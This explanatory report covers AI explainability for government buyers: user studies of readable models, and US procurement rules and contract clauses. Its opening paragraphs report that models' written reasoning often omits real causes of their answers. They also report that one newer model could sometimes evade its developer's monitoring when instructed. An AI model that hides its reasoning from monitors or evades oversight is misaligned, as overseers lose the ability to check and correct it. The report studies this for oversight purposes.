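Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The network generates this text word by word, and most of the computation happens between one word and the next, where nobody can read it. The text often influences the answer, but it is not guaranteed to mention everything else that did. It therefore differs from the path through a decision tree, which consists of the tests that produce the output.

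Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the reasoning of 12 openly available models mentions what caused their answers. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer, so it was known to be one real cause. The worst model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its cases, and the best model's in 89.9%.

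These percentages are uncertain, as Young notes that three ways of judging whether a text acknowledges a hint gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An agency that stores only the final answers would therefore lose much of the useful evidence.

Newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and reports that it breaks security and safety restrictions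 less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Changes in design could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

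A model's written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. An investigator who finds a plan to break the rules in it has learned something important. But finding no such plan proves much less, and a benefits office should not treat the reasoning as a record of why it refused a claim.

Where the task allows, an agency can use a language model only to extract facts and leave the decision to a readable model. The depot could use a language model to record in three fields whether a mechanic's note mentions an oil leak, worn brakes or an overdue part. A small tree would then decide whether to inspect the truck. Young describes a related method in which a language model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it, so the program's steps are the ones that produced the answer. He adds that this does not work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into such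 a program. In the depot's version, a clerk can check the three fields against the note but cannot find out why the language model got one wrong.

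## Do people make better decisions with readable models?

The case for readable models depends on inspectors, officials and auditors using what they can read. In experiments, people who see a small model's workings usually predict its output better. Researchers have found much less evidence that they make better decisions, and in some experiments they were worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

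Results seem to conflict partly because researchers measure different outcomes. The table separates four of them, using the depot's inspector as the example.

| Outcome | What it means for the inspector | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She knows what the tree will do with truck 42 | Ask people to predict the model's output |
| Trust | She believes that the tree is usually right | Questionnaire |
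| Catching errors | She overrules the tree when it releases a defective truck | Count how often people reject wrong outputs |
| Deciding better | Her final decisions are right more often | Compare final decisions with the true answers |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes trust as a subjective measure and distinguishes it from reliance, which is what people do with a model's advice. For example, an inspector can rate the tree highly on a trust questionnaire and still ignore its advice.

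### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough test of readability itself. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited on a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether participants could see its weights. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

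In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people using an eight-input model whose formula was hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. Participants who had no model made worse estimates than those who had one.

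The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model did not account for this and priced them far too high. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did a visible formula make people worse at correcting mistakes? |
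|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First test | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of New York levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since someone studying the weights may overlook the third bathroom. The other is anchoring, or staying too close to a number already in mind. People who saw the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and they still had that guess in front of them when they gave their own estimate. The other participants wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number. The fourth experiment left out the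 guessing step, and seeing the formula still made people do worse, so overload is probably at least part of the cause.

Stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour. In the first experiment, people who could see the two-input formula rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input model did. They did not act on that confidence, and the difference in ratings disappeared in the second experiment.

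These participants were not professionals, and the model was a weighted sum. The team acknowledges that results might differ with decision trees or expert users. An inspector following truck 17 through two questions has less to take in than someone looking at a list of weights. But if she checks only that the tree has applied its own tests correctly, she could still make the same kind of mistake with truck 42's younger counterpart, which the tree releases despite its oil warning.

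The experiments point to remedies that take little effort. The depot could have inspectors write down their judgement before they see the tree's output, and its software could flag trucks unlike those in the training records. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they did not test this.

### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, produced far more user studies. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth reviewed the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as the two problem areas. Gunning and Aha report that the teams measured users' understanding, trust and task performance.

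About 12,700 people took part in the experiments. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, often online. Matt Turek, who took over as the programme's manager, lists the main lessons in a set of slides (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help. For example, an inspector who can see brake fluid on the ground doesn't need to read why the model flagged the truck for inspection. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

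Explanations can help people predict a model's answers more than they help them make good decisions. In one of the programme's medical studies, software looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays and explained its answers with similar images. Turek reports that radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at identifying the condition.

Turek also writes that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. This seems to contradict the apartment experiments, possibly because many of DARPA's teams explained each case individually, whereas the apartment formula showed the same weights every time. An explanation of a particular case can draw attention to whatever is odd about it, as the warning did in the fourth apartment experiment. It is hard to tell how general the finding is, because the slides give no effect sizes and the teams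 tested very different systems. Many of the systems were also deep networks with explanations attached, so they are weak evidence about four-leaf trees.

Other summaries are less favourable to explanations. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-studies, which pool the results of many experiments. Both concluded that the gains in task performance could not be credited to the explanations. People may well do better with an AI system than without one, but the system's advice alone could account for that. The radiologists mentioned earlier, who did better with saliency maps, are an exception.

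Rosenberger and colleagues tested whether readable models work better when they are tailored to each user. They gave 108 people additive models that predicted demand for rental bikes. For some participants, a program used each person's responses to choose which of 92 similarly accurate versions to show next. These participants ended up with different versions, but tailoring did not significantly change the quality of the insights they drew from the models or their own ratings of how well they understood them.

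### Giving reviewers a procedure

In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how a DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University had more success when it changed what people did with an explanation. In an early experiment, 124 people watched a program play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its next move. Each person saw a map of what the program attended to, charts of the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the program's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. Predictions varied widely from one move to the next in every group, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice.

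The researchers concluded that people were spending their effort working out how to use the explanations, so they adapted the after-action review for AI. The US Army devised this structured debriefing in the 1970s to assess soldiers' decisions.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. Participants watched a recorded game that a program lost, and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points. The explanation showed five of the moves the program had evaluated, the positions it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning after each. It contained ten known faults, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them noticeable. For example, the program predicted two soldiers from a building that could produce only one.

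Both groups saw the same explanation and stated what the program had just done. People without the review then searched wherever they liked. Those with the review also wrote down why they thought the program had done it and what they would change, and then had to finish examining each row of the explanation before starting another.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
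| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known faults found (with partial credit) | 23% | 8% |
| Reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

Reviewers who followed the procedure reported more problems, and a larger share of their reports was correct. But they still missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of what they reported was not on the list. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether the extra questions or the fixed order helped more.

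Alan Fern, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that success had varied widely when reviewers explored the AI in their own way. A depot that buys a readable tree should also give its reviewers a written routine. They could predict the tree's answer for a truck, trace the path, explain why it ended there, and write down what they would change. The experiment did not use a small decision tree, so it is unknown how much this routine would help.

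### Soldiers, loan officers and over-reliance

People can misuse a model's advice by rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion) or accepting it when it is wrong (automation bias). An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice reduces algorithm aversion but may worsen automation bias.

The largest recent military study found more aversion than bias. In two experiments, researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to an abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were reluctant to follow the system's recommendations, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this reluctance and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

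That result concerns trust and how soldiers weigh advice. Making soldiers less reluctant to follow recommendations improves decisions only if the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected are right. In targeting, a soldier who hesitates over a wrong recommendation may save lives, so an army should measure the rate of wrong strikes separately from how often soldiers agree with the recommendations.

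It is also unclear how well findings about the general public apply to soldiers. A survey experiment on identifying targets compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with a similar sample of the public. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge.

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, looked at both kinds of mistake. They asked 57 people who had some AI experience but were not serving operators to check 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also had a dashboard of post-hoc explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations.

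| Group | Correct decisions | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 74% | 29% |
| Chatbot | 71% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved the final decisions, but mostly by making people agree with the AI. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, almost the same as the chatbot group. This agreement would have done more harm if the AI had been wrong more often. The study is weak evidence, because the groups were small and some reported test statistics look too large for 57 people. Still, the chatbot group rated its explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group did, which is a reason not to judge a product by its users' satisfaction.

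Loan decisions are closer to ordinary government casework. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan requests. Some had no AI, some had an AI without explanations, and the rest had an AI with one of four kinds of explanation, including rules. People who were shown how much each input counted were no more accurate than the other groups with AI. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but those given them relied on the AI more, particularly when it was right.

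People also relied on the AI significantly more when its stated confidence was high. A benefits office that displays this confidence figure should first check it against actual outcomes, since officers may defer to "95% sure" whether or not the model is right that often.

*Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023) describes work with experts who detect fraud in online shopping and others who match scientific papers to reviewers. Popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve the experts' performance. A government fraud unit should take this result seriously, but it concerns explanations of other models, so it leaves open whether a small readable model would have helped the same experts.

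### How many leaves can a person follow?

Designers often limit the size of a readable model without testing the limit on people. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) applies the psychological limit of five to nine items, mentioned earlier, to the length of an explanation. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows up to 32 rules with five conditions each, arguing that people prefer simple rules when making decisions. A tree with five questions on every path meets both limits, but neither paper shows that a person can keep all 32 of its leaves in mind.

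The apartment experiments provide better evidence, though it concerns inputs rather than leaves. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including people who saw no weights. They were also the worst at estimating the actual prices. A formula that anyone can work out on paper can therefore still be too complicated to help with a quick estimate.

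*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) tested sets of rules on 600 people in six experiments, recording how often they answered questions correctly and how long they took. Neither the number of items in a rule's answer nor the repetition of terms had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), examined whether to define a term once and reuse it or repeat the full condition each time. At the depot, for example, "overdue" could stand for "over 10,000 km and older than 12 years". Naming the condition makes the rules shorter but gives the reader a new term to remember, which a limit on the number of lines does not account for.

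Decision trees help people predict what a program will do. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted a program's actions from either a decision tree or written descriptions. Those with the tree averaged more than one extra correct answer, yet participants rated one of the written versions as more useful. In a small experiment in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people used decision aids by hand. They worked faster with a tree or a rule list than with a neural network, and rated both as easier to use and interpret.

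Some people dislike even very small decision trees. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, one participant called the tree "the most logical one", but several objected to a tree with only two inputs and two layers, and one compared it to a computer program. One suggestion was to mark the user's own position on the branch. For the driver of truck 17, that would mean highlighting the path to leaf B and leaving the rest of the tree in grey.

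None of this evidence gives a buyer a maximum number of leaves. The depot can learn more by giving its own inspectors trees of 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves and recording how quickly and accurately they trace cases. The test should include some trucks that the tree gets wrong, because an inspector who can trace every path correctly may still fail to notice a bad decision.

### Operators with seconds and auditors with weeks

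Findings about people who make quick decisions may not apply to auditors. In the apartment experiments, the visible formula distracted participants, who had to judge one case after another, and made them less likely to notice when it overpriced an apartment. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the same formula to find this fault in advance. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, and invented such an apartment for the test. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

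An auditor is in much the same position as those researchers. She can choose which cases to examine, study the model without having to make a decision, and come back to it the next day. Carnegie Mellon's work in the DARPA programme also suggests that explanations can help with this kind of task. Turek reports that a person with an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of the time at detecting secretly sabotaged models. Those models were black boxes, so the result supports giving auditors good tools as well as readable models.

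But more time does not guarantee a good audit. Reviewers in the Oregon State experiment had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, far longer than a soldier under fire would have, and still missed most of the faults. In the drone-alert experiment, participants reviewed incidents after the event, and many still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment involved professional auditors working for weeks, so the case for readable models in long audits depends more on reasoning and on examples like the apartment formula than on controlled trials.

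The evidence favours showing operators less of the model. An inspector at the depot gate may be better off seeing only the tree's answer, the path that led to it, and a warning if the truck is unusual. The auditor gets the whole tree, and the inspector can study it in training, when there is no time pressure.

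## How is an explainability requirement enforced in a contract?

The depot's auditor can study the whole tree only if the contract entitles her to see it. A buyer can enforce a demand for explainability if the contract describes something an inspector can check and states what happens when the check fails. Several recent US texts on buying AI help, but they mostly give the buyer documents, testing rights, usage records and security measures. None requires a model whose path from input to output a person can follow, so a buyer who wants one must write that requirement into the contract.

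### A clause that a product can fail

The two clauses below are invented illustrations for the depot's truck-inspection model. The first is untestable:

> The system shall be explainable.

A contractor could deliver the million-weight network with a SHAP chart for each truck and claim to have complied. The depot could reply that the charts do not show how the network reached its decisions, but the clause does not settle who is right. US courts generally read a hidden ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it, if the other party's reading is reasonable. The government drafted this clause, so the depot might have to pay for a product its auditors cannot use.

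The second clause is testable:

1. The contractor shall deliver either a decision tree with at most 16 leaves and four questions on any path, or a scoring sheet with at most ten entries. No other model may change its output.
2. For every vehicle, the system shall log the date, the model version, the inputs, the result of each test or the points for each entry, and the output. The depot owns the logs.
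3. The depot shall run 500 logged cases of its choice through its own copy of the model. All 500 outputs must match the log.
4. On vehicles that the contractor has not seen, the model shall be right at least 85% of the time and shall miss at most 10% of the defective vehicles.
5. The contractor shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model. The new version must pass the same tests before the depot uses it.
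6. The depot shall withhold 30% of the price until the model passes. If it fails twice, the depot may terminate the contract.

The four-leaf tree would fail the fourth requirement because it misses two in ten defective vehicles. A policy of releasing every vehicle would also fail it.

The third requirement checks that the software uses the tree the contractor delivered. If the software instead ran a model that disagreed with the tree on 1% of trucks, the chance that 500 randomly chosen cases would all match the tree's output would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

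The accuracy test needs enough defective vehicles to be fair to both sides. Suppose it includes only ten and the depot allows one miss. A model that misses 20% of defects in the long run would pass 38% of the time, and a good model that misses only 5% would fail 9% of the time. With 100 defective vehicles and ten misses allowed, the bad model would pass less than 1% of the time and the good one would fail about 1% of the time. Mechanics would have to take apart about 1,000 randomly chosen vehicles to find 100 defective ones. The depot could avoid much of that work by using past repairs, as long as they include defects that earlier inspections missed.

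A model can meet all six requirements and still confuse the inspectors. The depot could add a seventh requirement, for example that nine out of ten inspectors correctly trace 20 cases in half an hour.

### From the statement of need to the award

A purchase begins with a statement of need, which describes the problem before anyone chooses a product. For the depot, it would name the decision, the harm each kind of error does, and the people who must be able to follow the model. The statement does not bind any supplier, but the depot can use it to justify the limit on leaves.

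The depot may need those grounds if a bidder protests. US law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require, so a company that sells neural networks could protest that a 16-leaf limit shuts it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decides such protests. A general preference for simple models would be a weak defence. The depot would have a stronger one if it showed that an accident investigator must be able to find the test that led to a truck's release.

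The main federal guidance on buying AI is *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (AGORA, 2025), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 as M-25-22. It asks agencies to bring together officials with different expertise at the start, list the likely risks, and judge whether the AI will have high-impact uses. It applies to solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, but not to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system.

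M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to specify results instead of methods, and it warns against "overly-limiting requirements". A maximum error rate fits this advice, but a maximum number of leaves fits only if the depot treats a traceable decision as one of the results it is paying for.

The solicitation, or call for bids, turns the agency's need into contract terms. For high-impact uses, M-25-22 requires the agency to tell bidders what documentation they must supply. It only encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to prioritise documentation that helps with explainability. A contractor could satisfy that with a well-written account of how it built the network.

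The depot can reject a bid that does not meet the solicitation's terms. If it wants to favour the more readable model when two bids are acceptable, it has to list readability among the scoring factors, because a losing bidder can protest an award based on criteria the solicitation did not announce.

M-25-22 requires agencies to test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate bids, and suggests that they consider a test environment on their own networks. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that they have defined and the vendor should not be able to see. The depot could give every bidder the same repair records, hold back the test vehicles, and count each model's leaves and errors. If no readable model meets the accuracy requirement, the depot learns this before spending the money and can decide whether to allow more leaves or more errors.

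### Delivery and the right to look inside

The list of deliverables determines what an auditor can examine years later. The depot needs the model in a form that a computer can run and a person can read, a definition of every input, the training records or a right to inspect them, and the contractor's test results.

The buyer also needs the code that prepares the inputs. A decision tree might test whether "brake wear" is over 60%, while a separate program calculates brake wear from a dozen sensor readings. If that program is a neural network, an auditor could follow every path through a 16-leaf tree without knowing what the brake wear figure measures.

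A depot that has a copy of the model does not necessarily have the right to show it to others. Under long-standing US defence rules, the government usually gets unlimited rights in custom software that it paid for in full, but much narrower rights in software that a company developed with its own money. For commercial software, it normally accepts the vendor's ordinary licence. A contractor that fitted the tree at its own expense could therefore hand it over but forbid the depot to share it with an outside auditor. The contract should name who may read the model, such as auditors, accident investigators and a replacement supplier.

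M-25-22 lists rights to "code and models produced in performance of a contract" among the ways to avoid dependence on one vendor. Those rights would help if the contractor built the tree for the depot, but not if it sold the depot a finished product.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, is more protective of suppliers. It mainly covers large language models, and advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This is reasonable for a language model, because the weights are valuable to competitors and most buyers can learn little from them. Following the same advice for a small tree would defeat the purpose of requiring explainability, because the tests and thresholds are the whole model.

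The depot has the most leverage at the acceptance test, when it still holds part of the price. Under the standard federal inspection clause for custom supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. A hidden defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have found, so defects in a readable model are harder to claim as hidden. Anyone who reads the four-leaf tree can see that it ignores the oil warning on some trucks. If the depot accepted the tree without reading it, the contractor could argue that this defect was never hidden.

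### Monitoring, withheld payment and false claims

After delivery, the depot depends on its logs and on notice of changes. M-25-22 requires contracts to let the agency monitor performance and risk regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. Vendors must allow enough access and time for independent evaluations. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. M-25-22 also encourages, but does not require, terms that make the vendor meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

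A change notice is far more useful when the model is readable. If the contractor raises the distance limit from 10,000 to 12,000 km, the depot can list every kind of truck that will now get a different answer. With a new version of the network, the depot can replay its logged cases and count the answers that changed, but it cannot list the changes for cases that have not come up yet.

If the model fails, the depot would normally start with the milder remedies. It can withhold the unpaid part of the price, require the contractor to correct the fault, or accept the model at a lower price. If the government terminates the contract for default, it can usually charge the contractor the extra cost of buying a replacement. Under the acquisition rules the General Services Administration adopted for its own contracts (GSA, 2026), poor performance that continues over time or affects several contracts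 may be grounds for considering debarment, which bars a company from new federal contracts. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment.

The False Claims Act provides the heaviest financial penalty. A contractor that knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for payment owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. A testable clause makes a false statement easier to prove. A contractor that certifies a 16-leaf limit and delivers a tree with 40 leaves has made a false statement, whereas one that certifies a network as "explainable" can say it sincerely believed that.

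The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. M-26-04 advises agencies to label its requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label helps, but the US Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material. The court added that paying in full despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the government did not treat the requirement as material. A depot that notices missing logs in March and keeps paying in full until December would therefore weaken its own case.

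### The terms for buying language models

The newest US contract terms are written for large language models, so most of them would not apply to the depot's decision tree. They would apply if the depot bought a language model to extract facts from mechanics' notes.

M-26-04 implements a July 2025 executive order that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. For each purchase, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

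- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, often called a card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, content filters, the vendor's bias tests and the model's standing instructions. It can also ask for features that make the model cite its sources. A citation lets a clerk check a claim against a document, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim. M-26-04 therefore covers disclosure and output, but not the decision path. It excludes national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

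In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply M-26-04. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on a report by DefenseScoop, describes three attachments: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, standard wording for solicitations, and standard wording for contracts. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond after the department gives written notice of an output that seems to break the principles. Officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase, but they may not ignore the underlying policy.

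The 15-day period gives the department a date after which it can act, which a promise of truthfulness alone does not. But the period starts with a bad output, and the contractor can presumably correct that by adding a filter or changing the model's instructions, without finding out why the model produced it.

Only the GSA has come close to asking for a decision path. It negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, and it spent most of 2026 rewriting one clause, 552.239-7001. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), applied to AI systems in general. If a system reasoned, retrieved documents or acted in several steps, it had to summarise the steps between input and output, including its "decision points". It also had to give a rationale whenever it chose which model should handle a request. If asked, the contractor had to supply existing documentation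 of the system's decision-making processes and logic.

Suppliers strongly criticised the breadth of the March draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and GSA published a revised version for comment in June. The final clause, issued on 28 September and mandatory in new GSA solicitations from 19 October, requires less than the March draft did. It calls for "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A system that works in several steps must summarise the steps it records, both in the user interface, if there is one, and in an audit trail that other software can read. The clause states that this summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

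Suppose the depot asks a language model whether truck 17 needs an inspection. The audit trail might show that the model looked up the truck's distance, searched a repair manual and opened an old work order. An investigator could see from this that the model never checked the oil warning. But if the model had read all the right files and still given the wrong answer, the trail might not show why.

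The final clause may also give the buyer weaker rights to the audit trail. Under the March draft, the government owned the "data outputs", which included logs that contained government data. Mondaq reports that the final version excludes logs and metadata from that term. A buyer who wants to keep the logs after the contract ends should claim them separately.

According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must permanently delete government data and any customised version of the model, including its weights, when a contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential data but could destroy evidence in a dispute over a decision made two years earlier. The depot should order the contractor to hand over the model version and its logs before deletion.

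Other parts of the clause give buyers power over a model they cannot interpret. The contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a language model, and must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. If an outside developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the buyer within five business days. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

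If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, the agency could recover at most $100,000 of that cost.

GSA also dropped a vague requirement, for reasons that apply equally to "explainable". Earlier drafts obliged contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles", whereas the final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, says the changes show how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Reasonable efforts are easier to promise, but a wrong answer no longer proves a breach, because the contractor may have made those efforts and still failed.

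Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to include them in its contracts. The standards are to cover risks such as tampering, poisoned training data and theft. A contractor could protect the million-weight network against all of these without making it any easier to read. The provision on human judgement in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act deals with the use of weapons, and would not add a right to a readable model either.

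| Instrument | What it covers | What the buyer gets | Does it reach the decision path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (2025) | Most AI that agencies buy, outside national security systems | Tests on the agency's own data, monitoring, documentation | No |
| M-26-04 (2025) | Language models | Documents about the model and a way to report outputs | No |
| Pentagon guidance (October 2026) | Language models that the Pentagon buys | The same disclosures, and a response within 15 business days | No |
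| GSA clause (October 2026) | Language-model products bought through GSA that handle government data | Data security, change notices, suspension, an audit trail | Only a summary of recorded steps |
| Section 1513 (2026 act) | AI that the Pentagon buys | Security standards | No |

### Whether agencies can use these powers

The GSA clause and the Pentagon's guidance both date from the autumn of 2026, so these newest terms have had little time to work. The Vanguard USA expects the first practical test when Pentagon solicitations include the new wording. GSA adopted its clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it can still change the text during formal rulemaking.

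Older evidence suggests that agencies are slow to turn policy into contract terms. In 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and recommended that it write some. M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which tells its contracting officers how to carry out the memorandum, is dated 8 May. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the missing tools, which turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The second sample clause and the form in the Pentagon's guidance are both examples.

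Agencies may also rely too much on what vendors report about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both criticisms, since the bias tests an agency may request are the vendor's own, and agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". M-25-22's rule about hidden test data is a partial remedy because it also covers language models.

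Explainability requirements need staff to enforce them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the department's acquisition workforce just as the strategy gives officials more power to waive requirements, and that this puts the integrity of procurement at risk. The shortage is a reason to write clauses that take little expertise to check. An overworked contracting officer who could not judge a 60-page account of a network's training can still count the 16 leaves of a decision tree and ask a clerk to replay 500 cases.

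An agency that uses an unreadable model may be the one sued over it. The Houston teachers sued their school district, not the company that had calculated their scores. A buyer can shift some of that risk through a contract term that requires the supplier to help defend the lawsuit and to refund the price if a court stops the model's use. Without such a term, the supplier could refuse to disclose how the model works and still keep its fee.

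The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company placed on military uses of its models. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic is still challenging the designation in court. The case shows that the Pentagon will act against an AI supplier, but the dispute did not concern explainability.

### The burden on small suppliers

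Every document, log and notice costs a supplier money, and a large company can spread that cost over many contracts. Suppliers' groups raised similar complaints throughout the GSA consultation. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. It also said that some duties on open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights, were unworkable. Even after GSA narrowed the clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation told FedScoop that parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market.

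A supplier that refuses the new terms may not be able to carry on as before. GSA sends contract changes in bulk to companies on its Federal Supply Schedule, a list of pre-negotiated contracts. *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (National Law Review, 2026) warned that under the March draft, companies would have 60 days to accept, and GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that did not. Within those 60 days, a small firm would have to list every AI system it used and check its agreements with each AI provider against the clause.

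The objection is strongest for a small company that resells or builds on another firm's language model. It must promise 72-hour notices and a record of the model's steps, but it learns about faults and changes only when the developer tells it. GSA addressed some of these concerns in the final clause, which no longer covers products in which the language model is incidental, passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and accepts some existing security reports as notice. M-26-04 also directs agencies to consider how much a reseller can find out.

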